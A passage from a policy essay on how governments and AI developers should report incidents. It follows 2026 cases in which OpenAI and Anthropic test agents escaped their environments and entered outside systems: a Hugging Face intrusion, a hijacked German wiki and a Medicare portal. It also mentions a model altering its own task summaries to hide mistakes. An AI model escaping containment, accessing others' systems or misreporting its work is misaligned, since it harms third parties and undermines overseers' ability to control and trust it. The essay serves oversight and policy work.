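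Virkkunen later gave a slightly different account of the sequence. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission's first requests had been about the companies' general precautions, and that it had asked about the incidents themselves only on the previous Friday, 6 November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. If she was right, the Commission waited more than three months after the companies' disclosures to formally ask these obvious questions, though it had been in informal contact with both companies throughout.

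She also said that both companies had been filing incident reports, but that these had not given the Commission an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission's questions about numbers may therefore be more useful than the individual reports. California's attorney general has already obtained a comparable count from OpenAI.

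The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month but might wait until January. The sources said that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory relies on Article 55's reference to development, and it spares the Commission from having to prove that the break-ins met the definition of a serious incident.

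The Commission had not opened an investigation by 6 December. Its spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so a formal case could also become a trade dispute.

### The Commission's powers and the maximum fine

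The Commission can order a provider of general-purpose models to hand over information and documents. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. This power would be valuable for OpenAI's prototype, which the company did not let its invited investigators test.

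The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can also vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists such an alert as a ground for the office to use its powers. The panel met on 9 October to discuss the loss-of-control incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that its members warned of poor security at leading developers and raised concern that many incidents may go unreported.

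Accounts conflict on whether the Commission can take a model off the European market. Scannell told MLex that it cannot, and that fines are its strongest power. AFP wrote that companies risk a sales ban. The disagreement comes from the Act's wording, which lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses. A company willing to pay the fine could perhaps keep selling for a while, but few would want to do so openly.

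The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, which would include OpenAI and Anthropic. It comes to €300 million for every €10 billion of turnover, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. Foo gives a maximum of 7%, but that is for uses of AI that the Act bans, such as social scoring.

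The July break-ins happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose these fines. The companies could argue that it cannot punish earlier conduct, even though Article 55 already bound them. The Commission would have a stronger case against violations that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment or a late report. A misleading answer to its recent questions would be the easiest violation to prove, because neither the research exemption nor the definition of a serious incident would matter much.

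Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers began. They have to supervise dozens of developers. Benifei told AFP he was worried about whether the office had the resources and political backing to act quickly.

### What the public would see

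Under both articles, the reports go to authorities, and neither article requires anyone to publish them, even in anonymous form. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, security and their own investigations when handling information from companies. Members of the Scientific Panel have also signed confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The Code of Practice provides for publishing some summaries of safety frameworks and model assessments, but not incident reports.

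After Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over the German developers' wiki, Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report about it but would not disclose when (Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). He said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned, possibly hinting that this one was not. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the takeover when it discovered it or only after the press reported it. OpenAI told the public that the episode was not a security incident, yet it filed a report under a law about serious incidents. It may have been acting out of caution, but the public cannot compare the two accounts.

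Anyone can ask the Commission for a report under the EU's general law on access to documents. Unlike the rule on data centres' energy and water figures, Article 78 does not declare every report commercially sensitive in advance. But the access law lets the Commission refuse a request if disclosure would undermine an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If the Commission opens formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will have a good reason to refuse until they end.

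The public would probably learn that a case had opened and, perhaps years later, why the Commission had imposed a fine or closed the case. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a first report may describe an unrepaired flaw and companies might be less candid if their reports were published. Neither reason explains why the Commission withheld the date of OpenAI's report on the wiki, since the date would not have helped an attacker or a competitor.

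## What operators should have to disclose after an incident

Most of the 2026 break-ins became public because a victim or an outside researcher noticed them, or because the developer chose to disclose them. Where a law required a report, that report usually went to an authority that keeps such reports confidential. Proposals for better rules differ on what should trigger a report, who should receive it and how soon, what it should contain, who else may see it, and whether anyone should have the power to investigate.

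Two of the proposals concern what the law should require. Bommasani and colleagues advised California in 2025 to set up a government-run reporting system like those for vaccine reactions and vehicle defects. States have since passed laws that Arnold and Llerena, writing just after the Hugging Face intrusion, want to widen. Three other proposals mainly design the report itself: the OECD's common reporting framework, a template by Dixon and Frase for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a template by Sidhu and colleagues, who also compare the other two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives the industry's position. The forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

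| Proposal | Trigger | How much to report, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | A tightly defined set of harms, which the agency can widen later | More documents for more severe incidents |
| Arnold and Llerena | Events that change what outsiders know about the risks, even without harm | A short notice, then a full report; periodic reports for many events |
| OECD framework | Actual harm | Detailed causes and affected groups from the outset |
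| Dixon and Frase | Every incident and near miss | Technical documents, severity and causes from the outset |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Left open | What the reporter knows at first, with fuller causes later |
| Frontier Model Forum | Specific events with concrete thresholds; near misses stay voluntary | Deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis |

### Harm, near misses and listed events

The OECD's definition covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so an accident during a developer's own tests can count. It is also wider than the EU's list, because a disruption of critical infrastructure need not be serious or irreversible, and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights also count. But harm must actually have happened, which excludes much of what went wrong in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework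 within weeks* points out that even the EU's Code of Practice, which has a separate deadline for security breaches, does not clearly cover a website that agents have filled with messages.

Arnold and Llerena would require disclosure of the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of a developer's security. They would also require a report whenever someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, whether or not anybody is hurt. Their best argument for such a wide trigger is that state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so it would add little work for developers. But their test is too vague to serve as a legal trigger, because a company whose staff had grown used to strange behaviour would find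 less of it "unexpected". To address this, they would let an agency write the list of reportable incidents and revise it as incidents become better understood.

The Frontier Model Forum argues against broad or vague definitions of a reportable incident, because broad ones would bury serious reports among trivial ones and vague ones would lead companies to report different things. Its members would have to file the reports, but Bommasani and colleagues, who have no such stake, also recommend starting with a narrow definition, because overly inclusive reporting systems in other fields have drowned "signal in noise".

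The forum's plan for near misses is less convincing. It relies on voluntary sharing, which the forum's members have practised since March 2025 under an agreement covering software flaws, threats and worrying capabilities, including model autonomy. OpenAI's agents were already using their improvised message board in late May 2026, the same month the forum published its paper. It is not public whether OpenAI told the other members. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and searched its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July, which suggests the forum had not warned it.

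Bommasani and colleagues also suggest exempting a developer from some reports if it tests a model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. That incentive made sense in 2025, when the main worry was harm after release. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during training and testing, so the exemption would now reward the activity that caused the incidents.

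A listed event could satisfy both sides if a developer could recognise it from its own records. One candidate is a model entering or changing someone else's computer system without permission. Staff would not have to decide whether the model had been deceptive or whether catastrophic risk had risen, as they must under California's law, and they would not have to wait for damage. The rule would still need to address unwanted posts. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI's agents had left messages on ten more websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site. Anyone may be able to post on such pages, so "without permission" would not clearly cover those messages.

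### Who should hear first, and what the notice should contain

The proposals concentrate on reports to government. Arnold and Llerena say an authority should ask how quickly a developer alerted affected parties, but they do not propose a deadline. They think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face intrusion, may allow relaxed reporting timelines. That seems right for reports to a regulator, which mostly wants to understand what happened, but an organisation with a stranger's file on its server needs to know at once. The template of Sidhu and colleagues covers who was affected and how, but has no field for whether they have been told.

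Direct notice also works where no suitable authority exists. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. A business in one of the other countries could still receive an email, but it might ignore it, as Services Australia nearly did. A good rule would therefore require the developer to try a named security contact first and then the national computer emergency team, which most countries have.

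What an operator discloses should depend on how the recipient can use it. An affected organisation needs the times and time zone of the visit, the network addresses the agent used, the files it read or left, and any passwords it obtained, so that staff can search their own logs. A regulator needs more information about causes. Arnold and Llerena would ask how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the model had, how long detection took, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the developer. OpenAI eventually answered most of these questions in its two public reports, but California's law would not have required it to answer any.

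Governments disagree about how much checking should come before the first notice. Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said in October that his country and others had asked AI companies to share incidents immediately. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, replied that some recipients want "a really deep analysis" and others want to know straight away, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Lehane supported deadlines set by law. He promised that OpenAI would alert affected Singaporean organisations as soon as it was "confident" of an incident, but did not commit to a number of days. That promise would not prevent a delay like the one in Australia, where OpenAI took 29 days to become confident about the Medicare portal. A deadline should therefore run from the day staff record a suspected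 break-in.

A two-stage report resolves most of this disagreement, and the EU already uses one for cloud providers under NIS2. Sidhu and colleagues propose a version in which the first report describes what the system did and what the reporter suspects caused it, and marks each date and figure as known, estimated or unknown. The receiving body gives the incident a number so that later reports can correct the first. Sidhu and colleagues also want the reports to be machine-readable, so that analysts can compare incidents across companies.

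Victims may want an incident kept confidential. Lehane said OpenAI lets organisations affected by its past incidents decide whether to be named, and otherwise publishes a general account. A small firm may reasonably fear that being named will attract other intruders. A public agency has a weaker claim to anonymity, since the people whose records it holds may need to know about the incident. A fair rule might let the victim withhold its name until it has repaired the flaw, while the developer publishes the date and type of the incident on schedule.

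### OpenAI's framework of September 2026

After researchers exposed the agents' use of the German developers' wiki in early September, OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for disclosing such behaviour. It published the framework and six case reports on 16 September. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

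Each report under OpenAI's framework should describe what happened, any harm, how staff discovered the behaviour and what the company will do about it. OpenAI's technical staff decide which cases to publish. Deadlines of six and twelve business days apply only to the simpler cases. More complex cases, which may require notice to third parties, have no timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

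Outsiders have the most at stake in the cases that have no disclosure timetable. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face intrusion would have been a "Large Investigation", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). In July, OpenAI named its models the day after it found the connection, which was faster than its framework would now require. A short deadline for a first notice and a longer one for the full account would fix the problem without rushing the investigation.

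The framework is still useful as a routine practice because it covers behaviour that harmed nobody, such as a model altering its own task summaries to hide mistakes, which no law clearly requires a developer to report. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on a way to report incidents to the US government.

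### How aviation separates confessions from investigations

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport hit a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, responded with a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

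The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary and confidential. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes a mistake or hazard, and NASA's analysts may telephone for details. They then remove the names, put an anonymous version in a public database, and alert the FAA or the airlines to urgent hazards. Three conditions made people willing to use it:

- NASA has no power to punish anyone.
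- The FAA agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes.
- It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has not broken the rules in the past five years.

An airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of any accident and of certain other listed events, such as an in-flight fire. It must preserve the wreckage and the recorders. The board can demand evidence and publishes its findings, but it cannot fine anyone. American law bars the board's probable-cause report from damages suits, although lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports.

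Confidential reporting would suit the staff of AI developers better than the companies themselves. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May could have described it to a neutral body without accusing a manager or risking a charge of leaking. But pilots also report because they might die in the next accident, and an engineer has no comparable stake in whether a test agent reaches someone else's server. Anonymity would also be harder to keep than in aviation, because only a few companies run tests on this scale.

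For a company, the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for airlines is a closer model. The FAA generally does not seek a civil penalty when an airline discovers its own unintentional violation, reports it before the agency learns of it, stops it immediately and agrees to a lasting fix. An AI regulator could offer the same terms to a developer that searched its old records, as Anthropic did in July. These terms should not protect a company that found a break-in and did not report it.

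An AI equivalent of the accident board would need the power to demand records, since the evidence is on the developer's computers. Arnold and Llerena argue for investigative powers because an agency cannot know in advance which details will matter. Without such powers, the outside team that examined the Hugging Face intrusion could cover only the dates and questions OpenAI chose. Developers must also preserve the logs until investigators arrive. Sidhu and colleagues propose that developers keep logs in a form that reveals tampering, with a record of who has opened them.

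### A harmless break-in under three rules

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on historical research. On 3 March the agent guesses the default password of a small museum's website, reads an administration page and leaves without changing anything. The developer discovers the visit on 12 April. The table applies three rules to this case, one of which requires a quarterly report due a month after the quarter ends.

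| Rule | What the developer must do | What the museum learns | What the authority learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report actual harm | Probably nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tell the affected party within 72 hours of discovery | Write to the museum by 15 April | That it should change the password and check its logs | Nothing, unless the rule also requires a copy |
| Send periodic totals | Add one case to the report due by 31 July | Nothing | That one more test agent entered an outside system |

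It is unclear whether the harm rule would require a report if the administration page listed the museum's members. Reading their names and addresses might breach data-protection law, which could make it a serious incident in the EU. The developer would have to settle that question before deciding whether to report. It also has to judge whether the agent did any damage, although it can see only what the agent sent and received. The museum can check the server, which is another reason to tell the museum.

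Prompt notice helps the museum most and takes the developer only an email. But if the same agent entered forty other websites, each owner would learn only about the visit to their own site. The periodic report would include the total, but too late to help the museum. The two rules therefore complement each other, and neither requires a judgement about harm.

### How quickly the numbers grow

A rule that covered every attempt to leave a test environment would produce far more reports. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of Anthropic's tests. The calculation below applies that rate, assuming that one developer carries out 500,000 such runs a quarter. It also assumes, for illustration, that one attempt in a hundred succeeds, one in five escaped agents enters somebody else's system, and an official spends an hour on each report.

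| Event that triggers a report | Reports per quarter | Official's time |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt to leave the test environment | 7,500 | 7,500 hours, or about 16 full-time staff |
| A successful escape | 75 | 75 hours, or about two weeks for one person |
| Entry into an outsider's system | 15 | 15 hours, or about two days |

Just reading the attempts from five such developers would take nearly 80 officials, about twice the 40 people who worked on AI safety at the EU's AI Office before its enforcement powers began. The 1.5% rate is much too high for ordinary testing, because it comes from tests the model could finish only by escaping. At a hundredth of that rate, the same number of runs would produce 75 attempts. The real proportion of serious cases may be lower still. Anthropic widened the search of its old records and found no break-ins beyond the four it already knew about.

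The swamping objection is therefore correct about individual reports of attempts, but it is a weak argument against reporting break-ins. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, which would reduce the 7,500 attempts to one line of a quarterly report. An agency can also collect many reports without investigating each one. NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year, and its analysts look for urgent hazards and patterns.

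Developers that report incident totals should also give the number of runs, the type of test and any change in monitoring, because a total alone is easy to misread. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a count of incidents depends on how often harm occurs per use, how much people use the system, and how likely someone is to notice and report the harm. If a developer's escape attempts doubled from 7,500 to 15,000 while its runs quadrupled from 500,000 to two million, the rate would have fallen by half. A new monitor could also make a stable rate appear to rise. California already collects comparable figures for driverless cars, since companies testing them must report both collisions and miles driven. Without such a duty, news comes slowly. In the public database the paper used, reports of driverless-car incidents lagged the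 events by an average of 170 days.

### Lawsuits, attackers and early mistakes

Operators fear that a report will become evidence against them. California's suit against OpenAI gives them some reason to, since the attorney general relied partly on what the company had published. Lawmakers could copy the aviation rule and keep mandatory reports out of damages suits, as CIRCIA would for reports of cyberattacks. The protection should cover the report but not the facts in it, so that victims could still obtain the logs. It should not cover notices to affected parties either, because those are often the only record a victim has. It would be hard to stop lawyers from advising companies to put their admissions in confidential reports instead of unprotected blog posts, so the public may learn less than it did in August.

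While reporting stays voluntary, candid companies attract more scrutiny than silent ones, as Arnold and Llerena warned, but this is more a reason to require reporting than to oppose a requirement. The Indian Express writes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have, like OpenAI, reported incidents months after they happened. A legal duty would treat companies equally only if they all searched equally hard for incidents, because a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. To encourage searching, Sidhu and colleagues suggest that companies set targets for the average time to detect an incident, with measures such as outside audits if they miss those targets. A regulator could then penalise poor monitoring even where it had found no unreported break-in.

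Publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Bommasani and colleagues would publish general information about risks but give the details of a particular weakness first to whoever can fix it. Software already works this way: a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes after the repair or a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Lehane named those standards as the model for AI incidents. The practice is harder to apply when thousands of websites share the same weakness, because a developer can't write to all their owners. Arnold and Llerena would let the government warn vulnerable companies, which seems the best available answer, though a warning sent so widely is likely to leak.

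Early reports are often wrong, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. It thinks deadlines that assume a finished analysis will produce unreliable reports or impose unrealistic burdens. Anthropic's July account was incomplete, and the company later withdrew part of its explanation. A rule can allow for this by requiring less information at first. OpenAI's email to Services Australia said it had found no evidence that its agent had reached passwords. Under the scheme of Sidhu and colleagues, OpenAI could have marked that point "unknown", and the agency would then have known to check its passwords. The email was inaccurate even after four weeks of checking. The forum's objection is therefore a better argument for a short first notice than for a late one.

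The forum also fears that companies will share less with one another if sharing can create a duty to report. A legislature can address this by specifying that telling a competitor about an incident does not itself create that duty. Companies should still have to report any incident on the list, or they could avoid the duty by telling their competitors first.

### Reports to the police

British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school in the Canadian province, alleging that the company failed to report violent activity by the shooter on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). This problem differs from the break-ins because the model need not have malfunctioned, and the company would be giving information about a customer's private conversations to the police, who can search that person's home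 or make an arrest.

The case for a duty is strongest when staff already believe that a user is planning to kill someone. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* that therapists must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens, despite their usual duty of confidentiality. A chatbot company has far more users than a therapist has patients and knows them much less well. Many of those users are writing fiction, venting anger or asking about the news.

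Automatic reporting to police would accuse many innocent people. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would give police the names of about 10,000 innocent people along with the 90. Human reviewers could remove most of the mistakes, but they would also dismiss some real threats.

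American law on child sexual abuse images offers a workable way to limit a duty to report threats. Online services must report such images once they know of them, but they have no general duty to search for them. Similarly, a company would have to report a threat only after an employee had reviewed the conversation and concluded that an attack was likely. As with break-ins, a company could avoid the duty by not looking, but that may be acceptable here because the alternative is to require constant surveillance of everyone's conversations. Canada's federal privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to. If British Columbia wins its case, the court will have turned part of that permission into a duty, and other chatbot operators will probably begin reporting users they would previously only have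 banned.
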